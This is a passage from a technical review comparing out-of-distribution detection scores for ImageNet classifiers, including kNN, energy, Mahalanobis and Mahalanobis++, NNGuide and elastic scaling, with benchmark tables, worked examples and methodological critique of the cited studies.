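Sun and colleagues concede that nearest-neighbour distance does not perform well on an ordinary classifier. Their best results come from a second ResNet-50, trained with a supervised contrastive loss that draws the features of same-class images together. On this network, kNN's average FPR95 fell to 38.47% and its AUROC rose to 90.91%. FPR95 roughly halved on iNaturalist, to 30.18%, and fell by about 20 points on each scene set, but rose from 10.90% to 15.55% on Textures.

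They report that kNN on the contrastive network beats the best baseline by 18.01 points. That baseline is ODIN on the cross-entropy network, so the comparison changes both the score and the network. The only other score they tested on the contrastive network is SSD+, a Mahalanobis-type score that averaged 63.24%, so the energy score is the obvious missing test.

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared energy and kNN on a ResNet-50 from Sun and colleagues' code repository. This is probably the contrastive network, since its accuracy of 78.73% is close to that network's 79.10%. Over the four sets, FPR95 was 39.62% for energy and 43.22% for kNN. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apparently used the same weights, since their energy results are within 0.2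 points of Park and colleagues' on all four sets. Their FPR95 averaged 39.6% for energy and 39.5% for kNN.

If these are the contrastive weights, the new training helped energy at least as much as kNN, so most of the gain comes from the network. In both later papers, kNN again does better than energy on Textures and worse on the other three sets.

### Normalisation, the number of neighbours and clipping

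Sun and colleagues ran their ablations, changing one setting at a time, on the contrastive network, so it is less certain how much each setting matters on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Normalisation had by far the largest effect. It lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points, and without it the detector accepted nearly every OOD image. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, an ID feature and its neighbour, both of length 20 with a cosine of 0.90 between them, are 8.9 apart. An OOD feature and its neighbour, both of length 8 with a cosine of 0.50, are 8.0 apart, so the OOD image looks closer to the training data. After normalisation the distances are 0.447 and 1.0, so the OOD image is correctly placed farther away.

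The best k was 1,000 with all the training features in the bank and 10 with a random 1% of them, which is the same share of the bank in both cases. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th. Contrastive training adds a small network, the projection head, that compresses the final feature to 128 numbers. Using that shorter vector instead of the final feature gave worse results on every test set.

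Activation clipping, also known as ReAct, is an older technique that Sun and colleagues combined with kNN. It replaces each entry of the final feature with the smaller of that entry and a fixed limit c:

$$
h_j^{\text{clip}}(x)=\min\bigl(h_j(x),\,c\bigr)
$$

OOD images sometimes produce a few very large entries, and clipping limits their influence. It can also change a feature's direction, which is all that remains after normalisation. In the vector (10, 1, 1), the first entry accounts for 98% of the squared length. Clipping at c = 2 changes the vector to (2, 1, 1) and reduces that entry's share to 67%.

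With clipping, the FPR95 of kNN on the contrastive network fell from 38.47% to 26.45%, and AUROC rose from 90.91% to 93.76%. Later papers found smaller gains. Park and colleagues report an FPR95 of 42.42% for kNN with clipping, and Liu and colleagues report 39.11%, each less than a point below their result without clipping. It is unclear whether they used the same checkpoint and clipping limit as Sun and colleagues, so the 12-point drop in FPR95 needs an independent check.

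### Memory and time

At four bytes per number, the full ImageNet bank takes about 10 gigabytes. A random 1% takes about 100 megabytes and does almost as well. Switching from the full bank to the 1% sample, with k reduced to 10, changed FPR95 from 54.68% to 54.32% on the cross-entropy network and from 38.47% to 39.18% on the contrastive one.

An exact search compares the test feature with 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, which takes about 2.5 billion multiplications and as many additions. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) puts one pass through a ResNet-50 at 5.42 billion operations, so the search needs nearly as much arithmetic as the network. However, the search is easy to run in parallel. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast similarity search, and measured 10.31 milliseconds per image for kNN, 7.04 for energy and 35.83 for Mahalanobis. With 1% of the features,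 kNN took 7.04 milliseconds, the same as energy.

Liu and colleagues' timings are less favourable to kNN. It took 258 seconds to process five OOD sets, while SSD, another Mahalanobis-type score, took 75. Running time evidently depends on the hardware and the code as well as on the method.

### Variants that keep the neighbour bank

Several later methods keep the stored features but change how the detector uses them. NNGuide, by Park and colleagues, multiplies the energy score of the test image by a guidance term computed from its neighbours:

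$$
S_{\text{NNGuide}}(x)=S_{\text{energy}}(x)\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_{(i)}\cos\bigl(z_{(i)},z\bigr)
$$

Here s₍ᵢ₎ is the energy score of a stored image, and the sum runs over the k stored images for which the product of energy and cosine is largest. If the three neighbours from the earlier example have energy scores of 10, 20 and 15, the products are 9.5, 18 and 9. With k = 2, the guidance term is the average of 18 and 9.5, or 13.75. If the test image has an energy score of 12, its NNGuide score is 12 × 13.75 = 165. The second-closest neighbour contributes most because the network was more confident about it.

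Park and colleagues stored 1% of the features and used k = 10. On their ResNet-50, NNGuide lowered the average FPR95 across four datasets from 43.22% to 26.86%, but raised it on Textures from 17.45% to 24.93%.

In an ablation of NNGuide, the averages also include a fifth OOD set, OpenImage-O. FPR95 was 42.73% for kNN, 40.01% for energy and 33.53% for the plain product of the two scores. The guidance term alone, which is kNN with the stored features weighted by confidence, reached 30.31%, and full NNGuide reached 27.81%. The weighting therefore accounts for most of the improvement over kNN in FPR95. It accounts for about half of the improvement in AUROC, which was 90.19% for kNN, 91.58% for the guidance term and 92.89% for NNGuide.

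Feature bank enhancement, by Liu and colleagues, changes only the stored features. For each of the 2,048 entries in the feature vector, it computes the mean over the training images and a maximum distance from that mean, set at a chosen percentile. It moves any stored value farther away than this back to the maximum distance. For example, if the mean is 0.4 and the maximum distance is 0.9, a stored value of 3.0 becomes 1.3. ReAct, by contrast, also clips the features of test images.

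Using the enhanced bank with kNN on a ResNet-50 lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points. Liu and colleagues' main result, however, uses it with NNGuide. Across five OOD sets, FPR95 was 38.88% for kNN, 27.88% for NNGuide and 25.29% for NNGuide with the enhanced bank, so the bank accounts for only 2.59 points of the 13.59-point improvement over kNN.

Elastic scaling, by Hassan and colleagues, divides the kNN distance by a measure of how strongly the image activates the network. Before it computes the final feature, a ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 values for each of 2,048 channels. Hassan and colleagues take one statistic aⱼ per channel, such as the mean of its grid, clip it at a limit c and add up the results:

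$$
S_{\text{elastic}}(x)=-\frac{r_k(x)}{\sum_{j}\min\bigl(a_j(x),\,c\bigr)}
$$

An image with strong activations gets a smaller scaled distance, so it looks more like ID data. The clipping limit was chosen using ID images with added noise as stand-ins for OOD images, which avoids tuning on the test sets.

On an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 with k = 50, scaling by the channel means cut the four-set FPR95 from 64.05% to 31.11%. Standard deviations and maxima worked less well, at 39.85% and 39.60%. The means also helped on three other convolutional networks:

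- **ResNet-34:** from 73.26% to 34.69%
- **MobileNet-v2:** from 75.54% to 46.77%
- **DenseNet-121:** from 74.01% to 43.55%

The AUROC values in this experiment can't be right. For kNN on Textures, Hassan and colleagues report an FPR95 of 16.29% and an AUROC of 99.43%, but with that FPR95 the AUROC can be at most 99.19%.

The FPR95 results also need careful interpretation, because Hassan and colleagues' formula for kNN uses raw features, without normalisation. The channel means are the entries of the final feature, so their sum measures its length. If the code also omits normalisation, dividing by this sum partly compensates, and some of the gain may come only from correcting a weak baseline. If the code does normalise, the division restores information about length that normalisation removed.

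The improvement doesn't require the neighbour bank either. On the same ResNet-50, applying the scaling to the energy score lowered FPR95 from 57.48% to 28.42%, which is better than scaled kNN. Adding ReAct lowered it further, to 17.02%.

The next table compares each variant's FPR95 on the four sets with the plain kNN result from the same paper. All the networks are ResNet-50s, but Hassan and colleagues used different weights from the other two groups.

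| Paper and score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, kNN | 37.53 | 54.57 | 63.34 | 17.45 | 43.22 |
| NNGuide | 12.02 | 31.62 | 38.88 | 24.93 | 26.86 |
| Liu and colleagues, kNN | 30.40 | 51.12 | 60.71 | 15.57 | 39.45 |
| NNGuide with enhanced bank | 8.72 | 29.64 | 37.78 | 20.43 | 24.14 |
| Hassan and colleagues, kNN | 78.61 | 79.08 | 82.21 | 16.29 | 64.05 |
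| Elastic scaling (means) | 27.54 | 35.94 | 50.41 | 10.53 | 31.11 |

### Why textures are easy and scenes are hard

The contrast between textures and scenes also appears on networks other than Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50. On all four of Hassan and colleagues' convolutional networks, plain kNN had an FPR95 below 32% on Textures and above 78% on every other set. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on a ResNet-18 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, where kNN was far better than energy on Textures (26.74% against 55.23%) but worse on Places (47.84% against 42.77%).

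Liu and colleagues offer a partly tested explanation for iNaturalist, but not for the scene sets. They argue that Textures differs from ImageNet in its whole style, so its features lie far from the training features, whereas iNaturalist differs only in its classes. When they measured distances in a single entry of the feature, typical training values were closer to ID images than to either OOD set, but extreme training values were closer to iNaturalist than to ID images. These extreme values could make an image of an unfamiliar plant look in-distribution.

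Their clipping of the stored features tests this idea. It helped on iNaturalist, as they predicted, but only by 5.65 points, while the gap between iNaturalist and Textures was about 15 points. Extreme training values can therefore explain at most part of the difference.

Hassan and colleagues' results suggest that feature length is another cause. Dividing by the summed activations lowered FPR95 by 43 points on SUN and 32 on Places, but by only 6 on Textures, where there was less room to improve. This would make sense if scene photographs activate the network weakly but produce features that point in familiar directions. A kNN score on normalised features can't detect the difference in length, but energy can, because longer features usually produce larger logits. However, the doubt about normalisation in Hassan and colleagues' baseline applies here too, and they did not set out to test this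 explanation.

Park and colleagues illustrate a third possibility with a toy example of two classes. Points between the classes are close to training points, so kNN accepts them as in-distribution. A classifier is unsure near the boundary, so its score is low there. If scene photographs fall between ImageNet classes, kNN would do badly on them and the energy score would do better. The example does not show that SUN and Places images fall between ImageNet classes.

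Other explanations are guesses. ImageNet includes a few scene-like classes, such as seashore, lakeside and valley, and many of its animal photographs have natural backgrounds, so a forest or a marsh may resemble the training images. Some Places photographs may also contain ImageNet objects, which would add to kNN's apparent errors there. A close-up of cracked mud or woven cloth usually has neither an object nor a background, which may give it an unusual feature vector. Listing the classes of each scene's nearest training images would be a simple check of the first guess.

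### When the network changes

Sun and colleagues also compared kNN with Mahalanobis on a ViT-B/16 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. They report only FPR95. Park and colleagues tested the same two scores on their own ViT-B/16 weights and got the opposite result.

| FPR95 on ViT-B/16 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, kNN | 7.30 | 48.40 | 56.46 | 39.91 | 38.02 |
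| Sun and colleagues, Mahalanobis | 17.56 | 80.51 | 84.12 | 70.51 | 63.18 |
| Park and colleagues, kNN | 29.46 | 72.15 | 74.17 | 51.21 | 56.75 |
| Park and colleagues, Mahalanobis | 4.94 | 58.77 | 65.62 | 43.49 | 43.21 |

kNN performs best on all four OOD sets in the first experiment, but Mahalanobis performs best on all four in the second. Both experiments use the same architecture and OOD sets, so the reversal must come from the weights, the settings or the code.

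On both transformers, scenes are hard for kNN, but Textures is no longer easy, and iNaturalist has the lowest FPR95. The same happened on Park and colleagues' RegNet-Y-16GF, a convolutional network, so the transformer architecture is probably not the reason. They describe both this network and their ViT as pretrained on ImageNet-21K before fine-tuning. That larger dataset may have taught the networks to recognise plants that are missing from ImageNet-1k, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

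Park and colleagues' full comparison covers four architectures. These are averages over five OOD sets, with FPR95 first and AUROC second.

| Network | kNN | Energy | Mahalanobis | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.73 / 90.19 | 40.01 / 90.80 | 44.58 / 90.93 | 27.81 / 92.89 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 74.24 / 75.22 | 88.70 / 68.85 | 64.87 / 80.29 | 65.92 / 81.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.45 / 87.62 | 38.44 / 89.01 | 39.34 / 91.73 | 34.20 / 92.14 |
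| RegNet-Y-16GF | 31.26 / 91.96 | 24.73 / 93.08 | 32.15 / 93.07 | 16.53 / 95.89 |

Among the three older scores, kNN is not the best on any of these networks by FPR95 or AUROC. NNGuide improves on both kNN and energy in every row, although Mahalanobis has a slightly lower FPR95 on MobileNet-v2. NNGuide's advantage also depends on the network and the task. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was only slightly lower than energy's (64.56% against 66.27%).

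Results from one network can show which score does better on that checkpoint and those test images. Each OOD set has thousands of images, so sampling error is too small to explain the gap of about four points between kNN and energy on Sun and colleagues' cross-entropy network. Measuring how the ranking varies between checkpoints would require more networks, including repeated training runs of the same architecture, rather than more test images.

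The effect of contrastive training is also uncertain, because Sun and colleagues compare one network of each kind. Their contrastive network trained for 700 epochs, or passes through the training images, and its classification accuracy was four points higher than the other network's. Its lower FPR95 could come from the contrastive loss, from other differences in training or partly from chance. Training several networks with each loss, under otherwise equal conditions, would separate these possible causes.

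## Density scores compared across many pretrained models

A density score summarises where the training features lie and measures how well a new image matches that summary, so it doesn't need a stored bank of features as the nearest-neighbour score does. The best-known density score, Mahalanobis, did far worse than kNN on Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50, but results from one network may not be typical. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared the two scores and 14 others on 44 public checkpoints. They attribute many of Mahalanobis's failures to differences in the length of the feature vectors.

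### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian cluster. Every cluster has its own centre, but all of them share one shape. Let h(xᵢ) be the final feature of training image i, yᵢ its class, N_c the number of training images in class c and N the total. The class means and the shared covariance matrix are

$$
\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i),\qquad
\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(h(x_i)-\mu_c\bigr)^{T}
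$$

The matrix Σ records how widely features spread around their class mean in each direction. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$
S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)
$$

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where ID features vary little.

Suppose a network has two-dimensional features and two classes, with means (2, 4) and (8, 4). Both classes have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation. Image P has the feature (5, 4) and image Q has (2, 7), so both are 3 units from the nearest mean in ordinary distance. P's deviation is horizontal, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/4 = 2.25. Q's is vertical, so its squared distance is 3²/1 = 9. The score is the negative of the squared distance, which is −2.25 for P and −9 for Q, so Q looks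 more like an OOD image.

For a ResNet-50, the 1,000 means and the covariance matrix take about 25 megabytes, compared with 10 gigabytes for the full kNN bank. The method has no settings to tune.

### Relative Mahalanobis

Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis in 2021 to improve near-OOD detection. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to it:

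$$
S_{\text{rel}}(x)=-\min_c\Bigl[d_c(x)-d_{\text{global}}(x)\Bigr]
$$

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, and d_global is the squared distance to the overall mean, computed with the overall covariance.

In the example, the overall mean is (5, 4). The overall variance is still 1 vertically, but it is 13 horizontally because the gap between the class means adds 9 to the variance of 4 within each class. P lies at the overall mean, so its relative score stays at −2.25. Q's global distance is 9/13 + 9 = 9.69, so its relative score is −(9 − 9.69) = 0.69, the same as for an image at the first class mean.

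Q's vertical deviation cancels out because the two classes do not differ in that direction. This helps when such deviations are irrelevant to the class, but it can also hide a deviation that sets an image apart from every class. Müller and Hein's averages fit this pattern. Compared with plain Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis lowered FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% on near OOD but raised it from 29.1% to 30.5% on far OOD.

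### Subspaces, mixtures and flows

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, describes the ID features with a subspace instead of clusters. It finds the directions in which the training features are largest, after a shift of the origin, and keeps 1,000 of them if the feature has 2,048 entries. The part of a test feature that lies outside these directions is the residual. ViM turns its length r(x) into an extra logit for "none of these":

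$$
v(x)=\alpha\,r(x),\qquad
S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=-\frac{e^{v(x)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j(x)}+e^{v(x)}}
$$

The constant α makes the average extra logit on the training images equal to their average largest logit. If an image has ordinary logits of 5, 2 and 1, an extra logit of 3 gets a softmax value of 0.11. An extra logit of 6 gets 0.72, which makes the image look much more out-of-distribution.

Dividing the extra class's probability by the total probability of the other classes gives e^v(x) / Σe^fⱼ(x). Ranking by ViM is therefore the same as ranking by the energy score minus v(x), where v(x) penalizes features that lie outside the usual subspace.

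NECO also combines a subspace with the logits. It calculates the share of the feature's length that lies inside the main subspace and multiplies this by the largest logit:

$$
S_{\text{NECO}}(x)=\frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}\cdot\max_j f_j(x)
$$

The matrix P projects the feature onto the directions that together account for 90% of the variance in the training data.

More flexible density models have done less well on ImageNet. Müller and Hein fitted a Gaussian mixture to normalised features and used its log-probability as the score. Its FPR95 averaged 56.3% over the 44 checkpoints, worse than MSP's 52.7%. A likely difficulty is that about 1,200 training images per class are too few to estimate a separate 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix for each class.

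A normalising flow is a network that transforms data into a simple distribution through reversible steps, which lets it calculate a density for every input. Zhang and colleagues left flows and other generative methods out of OpenOOD v1.5. In 2024 they judged that these methods had not yet been shown to scale to ImageNet-sized data and were generally less competitive. Müller and Hein did not test flows either.

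### How feature length distorts the distances

Müller and Hein set out to explain why, on NINCO, the Mahalanobis score accepted 31.3% of OOD images as in-distribution with one ViT-B/16 but 58.2% with a SwinV2-B, although the SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier. The ViT was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

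If a class really formed a Gaussian cluster in many dimensions, its features would all have similar lengths. The squared length of a feature would have

$$
\text{mean}=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu\|^2,\qquad
\text{variance}=2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)+4\mu^{T}\Sigma\mu
$$

where tr, the trace, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With 1,024 independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. The length itself would vary by only about 2%.

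Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared their lengths with those of the real feature vectors. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. For the augreg ViT, the real lengths roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions.

They also checked whether one covariance matrix suits all classes. For each class, they squared the relative difference between its variance and the shared variance in each direction, then averaged over all directions. The result was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 51% (the square root of 0.26). For the augreg ViT, the result was 0.05, a typical difference of about 22%.

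Suppose, for example, that class A has features of length 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, while class B has features of length 30 and a standard deviation of 3. With equally many images in each class, the shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. An OOD feature 4 units from A's mean in that direction gets a squared distance of 16/5 = 3.2, even though it is four of A's standard deviations away. An image from class B that is 6 units from its own mean, only two standard deviations, gets 36/5 = 7.2. The detector therefore scores the OOD image as more in-distribution than the image from class B.

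Dividing the features by their lengths gives both classes a standard deviation of 0.1 and a shared variance of 0.01. The OOD image's distance becomes 0.4²/0.01 = 16 and the B image's distance becomes 0.2²/0.01 = 4, so the OOD image is now correctly ranked as farther away.

On the SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors consistently got high scores, whether they were ID or OOD. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied only the OOD features by a constant. Doubling them brought FPR95 to zero, while halving them made the detector accept every OOD image. The detector also accepted the zero vector, which contains no information about the image.

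The squared distance from a training feature to its own class mean averages exactly 1,024, the number of entries in the feature vector, because the distance uses the covariance of those same features. A typical ID image is therefore far from its class mean by this measure, and the zero vector can be closer.

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, L2-normalises the training features before estimating the means and covariance, and normalises the test features too. On the SwinV2-B, this lowered the variance measure from 0.26 to 0.12. The ID images that the detector wrongly rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634, which suggests that the errors depended less on the class. On the augreg ViT, the variance measure stayed at 0.05.

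Sun and colleagues had also linked normalisation to feature length, but found that ID features tend to be longer. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs, such as those in NINCO, often had longer features than ID images, while artificial noise usually had shorter ones. They tested detectors on 17 kinds of noise and simple synthetic images, counting a failure when the detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. Normalisation cut the failures from 10 to 0 on the SwinV2-B, but only from 16 to 15 on a ConvNeXt-B trained without ImageNet-21K.

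### Results on the 44 checkpoints

Müller and Hein used the v1.5 test sets but set the threshold on ID images, so their FPR95 follows the usual convention. The figures are percentages, averaged over all 44 checkpoints. The first three columns of figures are FPR95 and the last is AUROC.

| Score | Near OOD | Far OOD | All five sets | AUROC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.6 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 85.0 |
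| Energy | 64.0 | 45.7 | 53.0 | 81.5 |
| kNN | 69.5 | 35.1 | 48.9 | 86.6 |
| Gaussian mixture | 65.3 | 50.3 | 56.3 | 86.2 |
| NECO | 59.9 | 36.7 | 46.0 | 86.2 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 28.1 | 41.9 | 89.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 29.1 | 42.5 | 89.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.8 | 30.5 | 41.8 | 89.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 53.3 | 29.3 | 38.9 | 90.4 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.9 | 23.0 | 34.9 | 91.2 |

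Normalisation improved Mahalanobis on 41 of the 44 checkpoints. Two of the exceptions were augreg ViTs, whose feature lengths were already well-behaved. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 of all 16 scores on 30 checkpoints. ViM had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ on seven checkpoints, by at most 3.2 points.

The averages hide differences between test sets. These are the FPR95 values for the SwinV2-B:

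| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 38.3 | 47.8 | 50.9 | 26.3 | 13.9 |
| kNN | 57.2 | 82.3 | 35.4 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| NECO | 32.6 | 48.7 | 39.8 | 17.6 | 5.8 |
| ViM | 50.4 | 75.7 | 35.4 | 15.4 | 1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2 | 81.4 | 41.5 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 31.3 | 62.0 | 28.7 | 9.7 | 1.6 |

Mahalanobis++ is best on four of the sets, but energy and NECO are more than 13 points better on SSB-hard. The logits evidently carry information about these classes that the distance to a cluster doesn't capture. On a DeiT3-B and a ConvNeXtV2-B, a score that uses the logits also did best on SSB-hard, but only by about a point.

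### Did normalisation decide the contest with kNN?

Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 comparison used normalised features for kNN but not for Mahalanobis. A fair test uses normalised features from the same checkpoint for both scores. When Müller and Hein ran this test, Mahalanobis with normalised features (Mahalanobis++) had a lower average FPR95 than kNN on all 44 checkpoints.

But plain Mahalanobis had already beaten kNN on 35 of these networks, so on most of them kNN had no advantage to explain. The table shows the five-set FPR95 for two ResNet-50s and four ViT-B/16s.

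| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | kNN | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 78.7 | 47.0 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50, torchvision v2 | 80.9 | 67.8 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5 | 54.3 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1 | 47.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B/16, original | 81.8 | 38.6 | 29.0 | 30.9 | 27.5 |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 84.3 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 30.4 |

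The contrastive ResNet-50 is the model Park and colleagues used, and is probably Sun and colleagues' contrastive network. The explanation works well for this model. Normalisation lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis from 95.5%, about what random scores would give, to slightly below that of kNN. The remaining difference comes from near OOD, where Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 71.3% and kNN 77.3%. On far OOD they were nearly tied, at 26.6% and 26.8%.

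SSD+ also uses normalised features, yet it fell far behind kNN in Sun and colleagues' contrastive experiment. According to Müller and Hein, SSD+ finds its cluster centres without using the class labels, whereas Mahalanobis++ uses the class means. That difference could matter, but they did not isolate its effect.

On the torchvision v2 ResNet-50, plain Mahalanobis beat kNN by 18 points. Normalisation made Mahalanobis slightly worse on average. It lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near OOD but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far OOD, so feature length must have helped to detect the far-OOD images.

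Most OOD papers use the older ResNet-50 weights, which have an accuracy of about 76%. Müller and Hein did not test these weights, but Zhang and colleagues did, without normalisation. On the same features, AUROC on near OOD was 55.44% for Mahalanobis, 71.10% for kNN and 76.99% for Relative Mahalanobis. On far OOD, it was 74.25% for Mahalanobis, 90.18% for kNN and 86.38% for Relative Mahalanobis. A Gaussian model can therefore beat kNN on near OOD with these weights, but whether normalisation would close the gap on far OOD remains untested.

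Results on small ResNets are mixed. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Müller and Hein found that normalisation lowered Mahalanobis's FPR95 from 69.46% to 46.15%, slightly worse than kNN's 45.55%. On a ResNet-34, normalised Mahalanobis reached 38.36%, against 46.24% for kNN. The difference in feature normalisation thus explains much of kNN's advantage where plain Mahalanobis fails badly, but it does not explain in general how the two scores compare.

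The two earlier ViT-B/16 experiments ranked kNN and Mahalanobis in opposite orders, and the ViT rows show that different weights are enough to produce such a reversal. All four ViTs have the same architecture and used ImageNet-21K for pretraining, yet plain Mahalanobis beats kNN on two of them and loses on the other two.

### Rankings on other networks

The choice of network also affects scores that do not use a density model. ASH removes the small entries of the final feature and rescales or replaces the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH was the best post-hoc score on the older ResNet-50, and that ReAct was one of the strongest. Both did much worse on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, while relative Mahalanobis did much better on these transformers than on the ResNet. In Müller and Hein's survey, a version of ASH had the lowest FPR95 of all 16 scores on the contrastive ResNet-50, at 40.6%, but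 its FPR95 averaged 90.7% over the 44 checkpoints.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two foundation models, large networks trained for general use. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2 learns from unlabelled images. They used CLIP without further training, added a linear classifier to DINOv2 and compared both with an ordinary supervised classifier. All three had a ViT-Base backbone.

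CLIP was much better than the supervised network on far OOD, but the result on near OOD was unclear. DINOv2 was better on both. Zhang and colleagues tested only MSP and the largest logit as scores, so the experiment doesn't show how density scores or kNN rank on these models.

Müller and Hein's survey includes three ViTs pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned on ImageNet. kNN beat plain Mahalanobis on the smallest (an FPR95 of 35.6% against 43.2%) but lost to it on the two larger ones. Mahalanobis++ beat both scores on all three.

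### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Earlier surveys that mixed architectures found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at OOD detection. Accuracy, architecture and network size varied together in those surveys, so any of them could explain the link. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) therefore compared 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet. The training recipes included adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network), various augmentations, contrastive learning, and longer, more heavily regularised training. They tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight OOD sets, including digits, clothing pictures and synthetic images.

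AUROC, averaged over scores and test sets, first rose with accuracy and then fell. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares rank orders, was 0.38 for networks up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19% and −0.082 for those above it. Most of the low-accuracy networks were trained adversarially. Across all networks, the correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for AUROC and, according to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, −0.04 for FPR95. Krumpl and colleagues computed FPR95 with a version of the OpenOOD software, so it probably follows the reversed convention.

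The reported p-values for these correlations are far below 0.001, but this doesn't make the correlations important. A correlation of 0.04 could not be significant with 56 observations, so the calculation must count each combination of network, score and test set separately, and these combinations are not independent.

Individual recipes show why accuracy is a poor guide:

| ResNet-50 recipe | ID accuracy | Mean AUROC |
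|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| Torchvision v2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

AugMix, which combines several altered versions of one image, slightly improved detection. Zhang and colleagues also found that it raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The torchvision v2 recipe uses both, along with other regularisation.

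Changes in the features may explain the decline. Feature vectors became progressively more compressed from the original network through MixUp and CutMix to torchvision v2, and the largest logits covered a narrower range. Krumpl and colleagues argue that this makes ID and OOD images overlap more. Their results from four networks are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it.

Torchvision v2 had the second-lowest mean AUROC of all 56 recipes. The only ResNet-50 trained without contrastive learning in Müller and Hein's survey used this recipe, so that model's result is a weak guide to how the original weights perform.

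Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC came from each source. The type of OOD image accounted for the most, at 34%. The interaction between score and network, meaning that a score does unusually well or badly on a particular network, accounted for 21%. This was more than the average differences between networks (10%) or between scores (7%).

### Comparisons within and between checkpoints

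A survey of public checkpoints can support a causal conclusion when it changes one thing and keeps the weights the same. Müller and Hein's comparison of Mahalanobis with Mahalanobis++ does this by changing only the normalisation, with the same network and images. Repeating the comparison across many checkpoints shows how widely the effect holds. However, the 41 successes are not fully independent, because the 44 checkpoints include eight ConvNeXts and six DeiT3s that share much of their design and training.

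Comparisons between checkpoints are harder to interpret. With Mahalanobis++, the SwinV2-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining had an FPR95 of 26.7%, while the one without had 40.1%. According to the checkpoint filenames, the first also takes larger images, 384 pixels wide instead of 256. The survey's results don't separate the effect of image size from that of the extra data.

The augreg and augreg2 ViTs come closer to a controlled comparison. They started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the learning rate and augmentations used for fine-tuning. Plain Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 25.7% on one and 54.2% on the other, so fine-tuning alone can make a large difference. Müller and Hein don't say which setting is responsible.

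Krumpl and colleagues rule out architecture and training data as explanations, but the recipes they compare still differ in several ways at once. They also use only one checkpoint per recipe, so they can't separate a recipe's effect from variation between repeated runs.

### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

Another problem is that a network may have learned the classes that a benchmark treats as unknown during pretraining. Pretraining on all of ImageNet-21K, for example, includes the SSB-hard categories with their labels, and perhaps the same photographs. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k removes these categories from the network's outputs but not necessarily from its features.

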